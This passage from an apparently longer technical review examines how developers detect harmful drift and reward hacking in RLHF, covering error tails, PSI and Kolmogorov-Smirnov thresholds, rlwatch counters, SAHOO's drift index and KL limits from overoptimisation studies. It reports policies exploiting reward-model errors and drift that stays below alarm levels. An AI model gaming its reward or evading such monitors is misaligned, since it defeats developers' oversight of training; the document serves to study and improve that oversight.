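True quality hardly changes in this construction, because the reference model would have given almost all the same answers. The drift is benign even though the score rises enormously, and the usual KL penalty barely discourages it. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together.

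Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If errors are independent of quality and have tails thinner than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, then the expected quality of answers above a score threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. Knowing the tail of the error would therefore help developers, but they can only see the tail of the scores. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores are strong evidence of light-tailed errors. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly Gaussian. Its scores for strings of random tokens were harder to classify.

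They then searched directly for strings that Starling overrated. A policy that used the best such string in 1% of its answers would gain about 0.02 in average reward for 13 nats of KL divergence, which is a very poor exploit. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, so heavy tails could still exist.

### When the error depends on quality

If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why quality falls in practice. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality depend on each other. Their theorem for light tails only describes the limit of ever higher scores, so it doesn't rule out a fall at ordinary scores like the one in the large-noise example above, which also has light tails. But 160 large errors among 16,000 scores would probably have been visible, so dependence is the more plausible explanation for reward models like Starling.

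Even a small dependence between a reward model's error and the quality of an answer can make higher scores go with lower quality. In one example, quality is Gaussian with a variance of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 4 to answers whose quality is between −1 and 1. The average error is zero at every level of quality, and neither quality nor error has a heavy tail. Yet an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of about 0.9, while one that scores 4 has an expected quality of about 0.3. Excellent answers are so rare that middling answers with large positive errors outnumber them among the highest scores.

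When a reward model's error depends on answer quality, a lighter error tail can be worse than a heavier one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which large errors fall mainly on poor answers. As the score rises, expected quality falls towards zero, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. A developer in this case would be wrong to treat a light tail as reassuring.

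The scores at the start of a run may not reveal such a problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs an example with three possible answers and a reward that is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature. The reference model gives two of the answers 49% of the time each, and the better of the two scores higher. It gives the third answer 2% of the time, and that answer scores highest, mainly because of the spurious feature. Reward and quality are positively correlated across the reference model's answers, but strong optimisation still moves the policy towards the third answer.

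### The tail in real runs

Only experiments can show whether exploits change real score histograms, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) gives one of the clearest reports that they do. While training was stable, the distribution of scores on a set of validation prompts stayed the same. After the policy collapsed into fixed patterns that earned unusually high scores, the distribution developed a long tail. Neither people nor GPT-4 judged the higher-scoring behaviour to be better.

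This long tail is in a later policy's scores, whereas the heavy tail in the theorems is in the error on the reference model's answers. The long tail appeared after a collapse that the researchers had already identified. They don't report how often one appears in healthy runs, so nobody could calculate a false alarm rate from the result. Healthy runs might well produce one. The researchers suggest that different data have different upper limits on reward, so a policy that learned to answer some prompts very well could stretch the histogram without exploiting the reward model. They conclude that reward scores and training losses don't show whether PPO is optimising correctly, and they recommend watching answer length, KL divergence and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model.

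Fu and colleagues measured how high reward scores can go before they become a less reliable sign of better answers. For each prompt, they put the scores of the policy's answer and a reference model's answer into the Bradley-Terry formula. The result, which they call the preference score, is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the policy's answer. It at first tracked the policy's win rate, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3, but the relationship weakened above about 0.8, which corresponds to a raw score about 1.4 points above the reference answer's. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and its reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly, so the relationship could weaken at a different point with another policy or reward model.

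The proposed remedy, Preference as Reward (PAR), trains the policy on the preference score instead of the raw score. This is reward shaping, which means transforming the reward before the policy learns from it. Raising the raw score from level with the reference answer to one point above it adds 0.23 to the reward. Raising it from four points above to five adds only 0.01, so the policy gains little from extreme scores. After one pass through the data, the length-adjusted win rate against the reference model on a public benchmark was 0.1% for the policy trained with ordinary PPO and 70.8% for the one trained with PAR.

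Shaping weakens the incentive to exploit the scorer but doesn't identify exploits, since it compresses a deserved high score just as much as an undeserved one. In the Llama-3.1-8B run described earlier, PAR reduced the fall in quality but didn't prevent it, and the win rate ended near 62%. Fu and colleagues recommend stopping when the training reward levels off, because in their PAR runs the win rate was still high at that point. An observed pattern like this can help tell runs A and B apart, but a developer with a different reward model would have to check that it still holds.

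A collapsing average reward is a stronger warning than a rising one, but it can come late. In another of their runs, which used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and an older algorithm, proxy reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate declined. The proxy reward crashed to about 1.7 only afterwards, so the harmful drift had begun while the reward was still rising.

### What the spread of scores measures

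The spread of scores matters because a policy learns from differences between them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to one prompt. They prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts, raised to the power −1/3, so if that average is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both true and proxy reward, however accurate the reward model is.

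One experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a larger reward model as the source of gold reward. One of the reward models tested ranked every pair of answers exactly as the gold reward did, but its scores were close together, with a variance of 0.11. Less accurate reward models had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and raised gold reward considerably faster. For the first couple of passes through the data, some of them worked better than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, their gold reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

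Low variance is therefore a reason to expect slow learning, whether the policy is getting better or worse. High variance doesn't guarantee quality, as a second experiment with public reward models showed. One model had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and raised gold reward no more than the others did.

The spread also depends on the scorer. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a writing policy's answers before training with its answers at step 120. Its two scorers are language models that follow written criteria, rather than reward models fitted to comparisons. One grades on a continuous scale, and the other uses a checklist.

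| | Step 0 | Step 120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous grade: average | 0.645 | 0.785 |
| Continuous grade: standard deviation within a prompt | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Continuous grade: prompts where all answers tie | 50% | 34% |
| Checklist: average | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| Checklist: standard deviation within a prompt | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Checklist: prompts where all answers tie | 19% | 53% |

The average reward rose under both scorers, but the spread grew under one and halved under the other, even though the change in the policy was the same. A rule that treats a shrinking spread as a sign of trouble would have flagged the change only under the second scorer.

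Training with the same reward method had mixed effects on the policy. It raised the score on a separate writing benchmark from 54.9 to 56.5, as judged by three language models, but also raised the rate of known reward-hacking patterns from 7.7% to 14.7%.

Li and colleagues point out that a low spread in scores can have more than one cause, and each needs a different repair. The criteria may be too general to separate good answers from better ones, or the scorer may have reached the top of its range. Every five steps, their method, EvoRS, has a language model inspect both the answers and the scores before it changes the reward. In their role-play experiments, a fixed reward and EvoRS ended with nearly the same variance within prompts (0.0061 and 0.0063), but quality on a separate benchmark fell from 60.9 to 60.0 under the fixed reward and rose to 65.7 under EvoRS.

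### What the average, spread and tail can suggest

Each statistic can still point to something worth investigating, as long as the developer keeps the alternatives in mind.

| Change in the scores | What it can suggest | What else could cause it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The average rises | The policy is learning what the scorer rewards, whether by improving or by exploiting errors | An easier batch of prompts |
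| The average drops sharply | Training has become unstable | Harder prompts, or a new reward model with a different zero point |
| The spread within prompts shrinks | Learning from this scorer will slow down | Uniformly good answers, one repeated exploit, or a scorer at the top of its range |
| The upper tail lengthens | A few answers score far above the range where the developer has checked the scorer | Real excellence on some prompts |

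None of these changes shows whether true quality rose or fell, because for each one, a healthy run and a harmful run could have the same scores. The changes are more useful for deciding which answers to read. If a new tail appears, someone can read a few dozen of the answers in it to judge their quality directly.

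## Which threshold rules are in use, and where do their numbers come from?

A drift alarm compares a statistic that measures how far the scores have moved with a threshold. Most of the statistics are decades old and well understood. The thresholds are less well justified, and the best-known pair comes from a 1994 text on credit scoring.

### The Population Stability Index

The Population Stability Index (PSI) compares two histograms. A developer picks a reference window, such as the scores of answers from the start of a run, and divides it into bins, typically ten bins with a tenth of the scores in each. The developer then sorts a window of current scores into the same bins and calculates

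PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of reference scores in bin i, pᵢ is the share of current scores, and the sum is over all bins. A bin adds nothing if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if its share rises or falls. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) gives an example in which one bin's share falls from 10% to 5% and another's rises from 10% to 15%. The two bins add 0.035 and 0.020, so the index is 0.055.

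The usual rule for the population stability index (PSI) is that a value below 0.1 needs no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 signals a material change. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these bands to an example on page 106 of Lewis's 1994 text. The example concerned when a lender should rebuild its scorecard, a model that sorts borrowers by their risk of default. Lewis did not tie the bands to any size of shift or to sampling error. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that practitioners use them without reference to how often they raise a false alarm or miss a real change. The upper threshold also varies. Minitab, a statistics package, puts it at 0.2 in its help page *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*.

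Du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* that a bank that predicts defaults over the next 12 months has to wait 12 months to check its predictions. In the meantime, it can use an index like this to check for one possible problem, that today's applicants no longer resemble the ones it built the model on.

Future AGI's *Reward Model Drift in LLMs*, a guide from a company that sells AI evaluation software, applies the same bands to reward scores. But in reinforcement learning, developers want the scores to move. AWS's *Monitoring RFT training*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, says the average reward "should increase over time".

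### How much training does it take to reach 0.25?

The index has a simple value when both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same variance. Measure scores in standard deviations, and let the current average be d above the reference average. At a score x, the logarithm of the ratio of current to reference density is d·x − d²/2. This averages d²/2 over the current scores and −d²/2 over the reference scores. The index, with very fine bins, is the difference between those averages:

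PSI ≈ d²

A value of 0.25 therefore corresponds to a shift of half a standard deviation, and 0.1 to about a third of a standard deviation. Using ten bins loses a little information, so a shift of half a standard deviation gives about 0.24. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, that shift is a half-point rise, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the new answers will be preferred 62% of the time, which is a modest gain for a training run.

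Best-of-n exceeds the threshold even at its weakest setting, n = 2. Suppose a developer samples two answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the higher score. The chance that both answers fall in the bottom tenth of the reference scores is 1%, so the share in that bin drops from 10% to 1%. The shares in the other bins become 3%, 5%, 7% and so on up to 19%, and the index is 0.46. The result is the same for any reward model that doesn't produce ties, whether its scores are excellent or random.

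### The same number at different sample sizes

Two windows drawn from the same distribution still differ by chance. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) gives the approximate distribution of the index without drift. For B bins and windows of m and n scores, it is the distribution of (1/m + 1/n) times a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom. A chi-squared variable's mean is its degrees of freedom, so ten bins and 100 scores per window give an expected index of 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. The table applies the formula to ten bins and several window sizes.

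| Scores in each window | Expected index with no drift | Chance of exceeding 0.1 | Chance of exceeding 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.18 | 83% | 19% |
| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 400 | 0.045 | 2% | almost 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.0036 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The formula underestimates how often small windows exceed a threshold. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples of 50 scores, compared each with a fixed reference, and found that 23.6% exceeded 0.25. Two windows of 100 should behave similarly, because 1/100 + 1/100 equals 1/50. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 scores in each window. The formula also assumes the scores are independent, but eight answers to one prompt tend to have similar scores, so 400 answers to 50 prompts contain less information than 400 answers to 400 prompts.

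With large windows, a fixed threshold can miss real drift. Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a shift with a true index of 0.1, using ten bins and samples of 500, and the measured index passed 0.25 in only 0.03% of cases. Without drift, the expected index falls as samples grow, although Minitab's page suggests that larger samples may need higher thresholds because the index tends to rise with sample size.

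The index also depends on the choice of bins. In another example from du Pisanie and Visagie, the shares of ten bins alternate between 5% and 15%, which gives an index of 0.275. If the analyst merges neighbouring bins in pairs, each of the five new bins holds 20%, and the index is zero.

An empty bin makes the index infinite, so programmers replace the zero with a small number. Future AGI's sample code uses one in a million. A bin that held 10% of the reference scores and is now empty then adds 1.15 to the index, more than four times the alarm level. With that code, a policy that stopped writing its worst tenth of answers would set off the alarm from that bin alone.

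### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bins. For every possible score, the analyst calculates the share of each window's scores at or below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. The rule raises an alarm if a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time between two windows from the same distribution.

For two large windows of n scores each, the test raises an alarm when the gap exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.027 with 5,000 scores per window. If two normal distributions have averages d standard deviations apart, the largest gap between them is about 0.4 × d when d is small. A shift of about 0.07 standard deviations is therefore enough to raise an alarm more often than not. If one standard deviation is one point, the predicted rate at which people prefer the new answers after such a shift is 52%. With 100 scores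 per window, the required shift is about half a standard deviation.

The 5% level is a convention, but unlike the PSI bands it has an exact meaning, because it fixes the false alarm rate when nothing has changed. In practice, something has nearly always changed. Du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues describe a bank whose customers go from 50% male to 50.5% male, with 100,000 customers in each sample. The test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although few bankers would care about the change. In reinforcement learning, the developer already knows that the policy has changed, so rejecting the hypothesis of no change adds little.

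The two rules can disagree on the same data. Future AGI's sample code draws 5,000 reference scores and 5,000 current scores, with the current average set 0.4 standard deviations higher, and labels the shift as drift. The expected PSI is about 0.15, which is only "worth watching" under the guide's bands, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap is about 0.16, nearly six times the alarm threshold.

### A counter for steady movement

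rlwatch is an open-source Python library that monitors reinforcement learning runs and alerts developers to problems. The documentation page rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* describes a rule based on persistence:

1. Ignore the first 50 steps, when the reward should be climbing.
2. At each later step, note whether the average reward has gone up or down.
3. Count consecutive moves in the same direction, and start again when the direction reverses.
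4. Issue a warning if the count reaches 50 and the total movement exceeds 0.1.

The page gives no source for any of these numbers. It suggests changes, such as a warm-up of 100 or 200 steps for rewards that improve for longer, or a count of 30, which speeds up detection but produces more false positives. Developers can also switch the rule off if they expect the reward to rise throughout.

The 0.1 is in raw reward units, so its meaning depends on the scorer. On a Bradley-Terry scale, a rise of 0.1 predicts a 52.5% preference for the new answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same rise is a tenth of the range.

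Requiring 50 consecutive moves is much stricter than it sounds. Suppose each step averages the scores of 512 answers, with a standard deviation of one point. Chance alone typically moves the average by about 0.06 points from one step to the next. For an even chance of 50 rises in a row, each rise needs a probability of about 99%, which takes an underlying trend of roughly 0.14 points per step, or 7 points over the 50 steps. The Gemma run whose win rate declined before its reward crashed had gained only about one point. Applied to unsmoothed averages, the rule would probably not trigger in most runs, healthy or harmful. Heavy smoothing would remove the noise, but then almost any sustained improvement could trigger the rule.

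A companion page, rlwatch's *Reward hacking*, covers sudden changes in the shape of the score distribution. rlwatch warns when the variance exceeds three times its baseline, or when a dip test, which checks whether a histogram has more than one peak, gives a p-value below 0.05. Again, the 0.05 is conventional and the factor of three has no stated source. Two peaks can also be normal, because a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one produces them from the start.

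The library's published demonstrations use a synthetic run and a small GPT-2 run with a deliberately wrong learning rate. Both show a policy that has begun to repeat itself, and neither tests the drift counter. According to the documentation, a steady rise may be reward hacking or legitimate learning, and the detector "can't tell the difference".

### SAHOO's fitted alarm level

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, set their alarm level from labelled data instead of borrowing a number. Their system addresses a related problem, in which a language model revises its own answers over as many as 20 cycles. Feedback on each answer goes into the next prompt, and no reward model trains the policy. The Goal Drift Index measures how far the current answer has moved from the original one. It combines four measures:

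| Measure | What it compares | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic | The direction of the answers' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning | 0.38 |
| Distributional | The spread of recent embeddings, by the distance needed to turn one distribution into the other | 0.29 |
| Structural | Length, number of lines, lists, code blocks and similar features | 0.21 |
| Lexical | How often each word occurs | 0.12 |

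Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the alarm level by running 18 tasks for three cycles each and having people label which answers showed substantial drift. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the number of tasks as six.) They chose the alarm level that maximised the F1 score, which balances recall against the share of alarms that are correct. The method allows a separate level for each kind of task, but the paper reports 0.44 for all three kinds (code, mathematics and truthfulness).

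This is better than copying a number from another field, because the labels connect the index to human judgement. But the people judged whether an answer had drifted, not whether it had become worse. An alarm level fitted to such labels identifies large changes, which may include improvements such as rewriting a wrong program into a correct one.

The results give little reason to treat the index as a measure of harm. On the truthfulness tasks it averaged 0.354, well below the alarm level, yet separate checks found 170 violations, including 91 fabrications. On the coding tasks it averaged 0.320, almost as high, but the quality of the answers rose by 18.3%. Sahoo and colleagues also report a ratio of quality gained to drift, which penalizes drift even when the change is the improvement.

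The experiment did not include a run of the same tasks without the alarm, so it can't show whether the alarm prevented any harm. According to the paper, new kinds of task need a fresh calibration, and if the original answers were already bad, the index only measures distance from a bad starting point.

### Size without direction

None of these rules measures whether answers have become better or worse. In the PSI example with shares of 5% and 15%, the index is 0.055 whether scores have moved from the bottom bin to the top or from the top to the bottom. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test ignores the sign of the gap. rlwatch reports whether reward has risen or fallen, but not whether quality has. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of tracking KL divergence, which they call "oblivious to the semantic direction of a policy shift".

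The PSI doesn't show the direction of a shift, which is a weakness in banking too. Folpmers (2021), in *Probability of Default*, notes that the PSI ignores how risky each bin is. A bank would get the same PSI whether its applicants became safer or a mirror-image shift made them riskier.

But a bank can work out the direction of a shift afterwards, because it has an estimated default rate for each bin. Potgieter and colleagues use these rates to calculate the most a shift could change the portfolio's expected default rate. If no bin's share moves by more than δ, the change is at most δ times the sum of the bins' default rates. With ten bins whose default rates average 5%, and a δ of 0.02, that is one percentage point. A bank can decide how large a change it will accept and set δ accordingly. Du Pisanie and Visagie likewise propose testing whether a change exceeds a stated tolerance, and choosing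 the tolerance according to the bank's exposure to loss.

This reasoning requires the default rate in each bin to stay the same, which du Pisanie and Visagie explicitly assume. For a reward model, the corresponding assumption would be that answers with a given score keep the same average quality throughout training. Reward hacking violates that assumption, so a developer who uses the banks' statistic can't interpret it the way banks do.

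Harmful drift can also be smaller than the alarm level. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) reports scores from four reward models used to train an image generator. Human experts judged that reward hacking caused by one of them, HPS, began at step 200. Between steps 100 and 200, the average HPS score for one prompt fell by about a third of a standard deviation, while the average from another reward model, CLIP, fell by about half a standard deviation. If the scores were roughly normal, the PSI would be about 0.11 for HPS and 0.24 for CLIP. Both are below the alarm level of 0.25, and choosing the reward model with the larger shift would have wrongly identified CLIP as the cause. This calculation is approximate and covers only one prompt.

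In principle, harmful drift need not move the scores at all, because a gain in style can exactly offset a loss in quality.

### Alarms as a reason to read answers

People who recommend these rules can reply that they never meant them to decide whether drift is harmful. Future AGI acknowledges in its guide that the bands come from credit monitoring and calls them "a trigger to look". rlwatch's drift counter has a warning level but no critical level, and the warning tells the developer to read the policy's answers and see whether they are getting better or stranger. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends tracking examples that have unusually high rewards but weak independent support, which gives the developer examples to read first.

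This defence is reasonable if an alarm leads someone to judge the answers without relying on their scores, and if nobody treats the absence of an alarm as evidence that the run is healthy. Future AGI's guide departs from this defence by also advising developers to block any RLHF run that shows significant drift until they have refreshed the reward model. A developer who followed that advice with a PSI threshold of 0.25 would stop many successful runs soon after they started.

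Even an alarm used only to prompt someone to read answers should improve on reading them at fixed intervals. If the reference window comes from the start of training, a successful run is likely to cross 0.25 early and stay above it, so the developer learns little from the alarm except that training is working as intended. Reading 50 answers every 100 steps would take little effort and wouldn't depend on the threshold. If the reference window moves with the run, the alarm can detect sudden changes, but slow drift may never trigger it. The rlwatch documentation warns of this for its own moving baselines.

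Threshold rules work best on scores that ought to stay the same. A developer can have the reference model answer each new batch of prompts and compare those scores with earlier ones. The reference model is fixed, so a shift beyond sampling noise must come from the prompts, the sampling settings or the scorer. A frozen reward model should also give a stored set of answers the same scores, apart from small numerical differences, and any larger change points to a software fault or an unannounced update. In both checks the developer wants stable scores, so the size of a shift is useful even without its direction.

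## Does distance from the starting model show when training turns harmful?

Developers can also limit the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which most training code already calculates for the penalty. Unlike the PSI bands, a KL limit can be based on relevant experiments, in which researchers tracked a proxy for true quality as the divergence grew. Within one set-up, quality rises and then falls along a fairly predictable curve. The peak moves when the reward model or the training algorithm changes, so a limit that suits one project can be badly wrong for another.

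### Measuring the rise and fall

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran the best-known of these experiments for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, because fitting a curve takes many measurements and the differences between policies are often small. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, and its scores served as the gold reward. The experiment had four steps:

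1. A GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on human-written examples, answered a broad range of instructions.
2. The gold reward model scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept back 10% for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.
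4. They optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and recorded both rewards along the way. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

With both methods, gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while proxy reward kept rising. The gold model's labels were cleaner than human labels because they never contradicted each other. Gao and colleagues left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which were barely better than chance and didn't fit the trend.

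### Two formulas for gold reward

The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves like an ordinary distance. The square root also appears in limits on how much a policy can improve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average can rise by at most σ√(2 × KL). Doubling the largest possible gain therefore takes four times the divergence. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a similar square-root limit.

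With R(d) as the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, the two formulas are:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm is natural, and β here is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. The researchers estimate both from the data.

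For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Rank the reference model's possible answers by proxy reward, and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The reference model gives every position equal density, while best-of-n gives position u a density of n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density, over the answers best-of-n selects, is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

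This comes to 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. The formula then accurately predicted the results of a later experiment that went up to n = 60,000. This is good evidence for the formula because they could not have fitted it to the later results.

The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. It also extrapolated well from small divergences to large ones, but the researchers had chosen its shape after seeing the full curves. The formula must be wrong near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes that problem but made the extrapolation much worse. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for proxy reward with either method, so they could forecast gold reward better than the gap between proxy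 and gold reward.

### Where quality peaks

Each formula gives the point at which further training starts to reduce quality. For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd, which is zero when

d = α / (2β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when

d = exp(α/β − 1)

Squaring these gives the divergence at the peak, which is α²/(4β²) for best-of-n and exp(2α/β − 2) for reinforcement learning. The second result is very sensitive to small errors in the estimates because it is exponential. The table uses illustrative values, starting from α/β = 3 and varying only β. The last column shows what happens if the developer stops at 55 nats in every case.

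| Change in β | α/β | Divergence at the peak (nats) | Share of the peak gain at 55 nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% smaller | 3.33 | 106 | 96% |
| None | 3.00 | 55 | 100% |
| 10% larger | 2.73 | 32 | 96% |
| 25% larger | 2.40 | 16 | 73% |
| 50% larger | 2.00 | 7 | 0% |

A 10% larger β moves the peak from about 55 nats to about 32. With best-of-n, the same change would lower the divergence at the peak by only 17%.

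Small errors look less serious in the last column, because the curve is flat near its top. If t is the ratio of d to its value at the peak, the share of the peak gain is t(1 − log t). A 10% error in β would lower the final policy's quality only slightly, but a developer using the limit to detect the start of harmful drift would miss it by 23 nats. With a 50% error, quality would fall back to the reference model's level before the run reached the limit.

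### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delay the peak. Gao and colleagues varied the reward model's size while training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and found that β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so the formula implies that the safe divergence rises exponentially as β falls. A limit that suits a large reward model can therefore be far too loose for a small one.

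Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that, more data also gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. Going through the same comparisons four times changed nothing, while using four times as many comparisons improved the result substantially. The coefficients didn't follow a clean pattern as the amount of data changed, so these experiments gave no rule for adjusting a KL limit to the size of a dataset.

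Aouad and colleagues propose such a rule. In their mathematical model, M comparisons can support a gain of at most

σ · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once the divergence exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further cannot raise the ceiling on quality. The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, and ten times as many comparisons add at most 2.3 nats. If p were 1, 90,000 comparisons would support about 12 nats. If p were one in 1,000, they would support about 5. Developers have no obvious way to measure p, which is a simplification of how well comparisons generalise from one prompt to another. The formula is also an upper limit on quality, so it doesn't imply that quality falls as soon as the divergence exceeds the useful amount.

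They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, this peak rose in line with √log M. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The experiment confirms that gains from data diminish quickly, but it measured the peak's height, and a KL limit depends on the KL distance at which the peak occurs. It also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

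Policy size mattered less in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. A divergence limit might therefore carry over to a larger policy if the reward model and algorithm stay the same, although two sizes are weak evidence for this.

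The KL penalty didn't move the peak either. At any given divergence, a penalised policy had a higher proxy reward than an unpenalised one but no measurable advantage in gold reward, so its proxy reward exaggerated the improvement more. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

### Why a limit doesn't transfer between algorithms

Reinforcement learning diverges much further from the reference model than best-of-n does before it reaches the same gold reward, and before quality starts to fall. Best-of-n selects among answers that the reference model already gives, so its divergence grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous policy. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty on divergence, it grew approximately with the square of the number of steps.

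In the table above, the reinforcement learning run with α/β = 3 peaks at 55 nats. Best-of-n would need about 10²⁴ samples per prompt to move that far, so a 55-nat limit would never stop best-of-n. If a developer used a 10-nat limit from a best-of-n experiment, the reinforcement learning run would stop at 79% of its possible gain.

PPO discourages large differences between the current policy and a recent version of it, which slows the policy's divergence from the reference model. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty on that divergence, and the researchers didn't know why.

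Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning initially needs a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but it then peaks at a higher gold reward. Proxy reward may therefore be a better measure of how much optimisation has occurred, although a limit on it would depend on the reward model's scale.

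### Equal divergence, different results

Like the PSI, the KL divergence of best-of-n doesn't depend on how good the reward model is. With n = 1,000, it is 5.9 nats whether selection makes the answers much better, leaves their average quality unchanged or makes them much worse.

A large divergence can also be harmless. Suppose the reference model uses British spelling in one answer in 100, and training makes the policy use it every time. That change alone produces a divergence of at least 4.6 nats, though most readers wouldn't mind it. If training instead raises the share of answers containing an invented fact from one in 1,000 to one in 20, the divergence can be as little as 0.15 nats. A limit of 4 nats would therefore rule out the spelling change but could allow the increase in invented facts.

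*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) considers tasks where a checker accepts some wrong answers, giving them the same reward of 1 as correct ones. The policy that exactly maximises the penalised reward keeps the reference model's mix of answers at each score, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong doesn't change on any prompt.

For example, the reference model might get 10% of its answers to a prompt accepted, with one in five of those being wrong. If training raises the acceptance rate to 90%, correct answers go from 8% to 72% and accepted wrong answers from 2% to 18%. The divergence from the reference model is 1.8 nats. On a prompt where every accepted answer is wrong, the same rise in acceptance produces the same divergence, but the policy has learned only to give more wrong answers that the checker accepts. Changing the strength of the penalty doesn't alter the share of accepted answers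 that are wrong on either prompt. In a real network, training on one prompt also affects others, which can increase or reduce the exploitation.

Limiting divergence from the reference model could encourage reward hacking if the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the scorer, and how large an error each exploit causes. Better answers use up some of the permitted divergence, so once exploits earn enough reward, the policy gains more by giving up quality and making its rare exploits more extreme. They think true quality would probably end up close to the reference model's. The argument is informal, but it also covers penalties that adjust automatically to hold the divergence at a target. Capping the reward removes the problem because it limits how much an exploit can gain.

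### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, using the reference model as the baseline. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such policies follow the same curve.

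They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. For each combination of model size and algorithm, they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference model. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries of 256 posts with the summaries in the dataset. Win rates generally rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. In many runs with a loose constraint, the policy performed best after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

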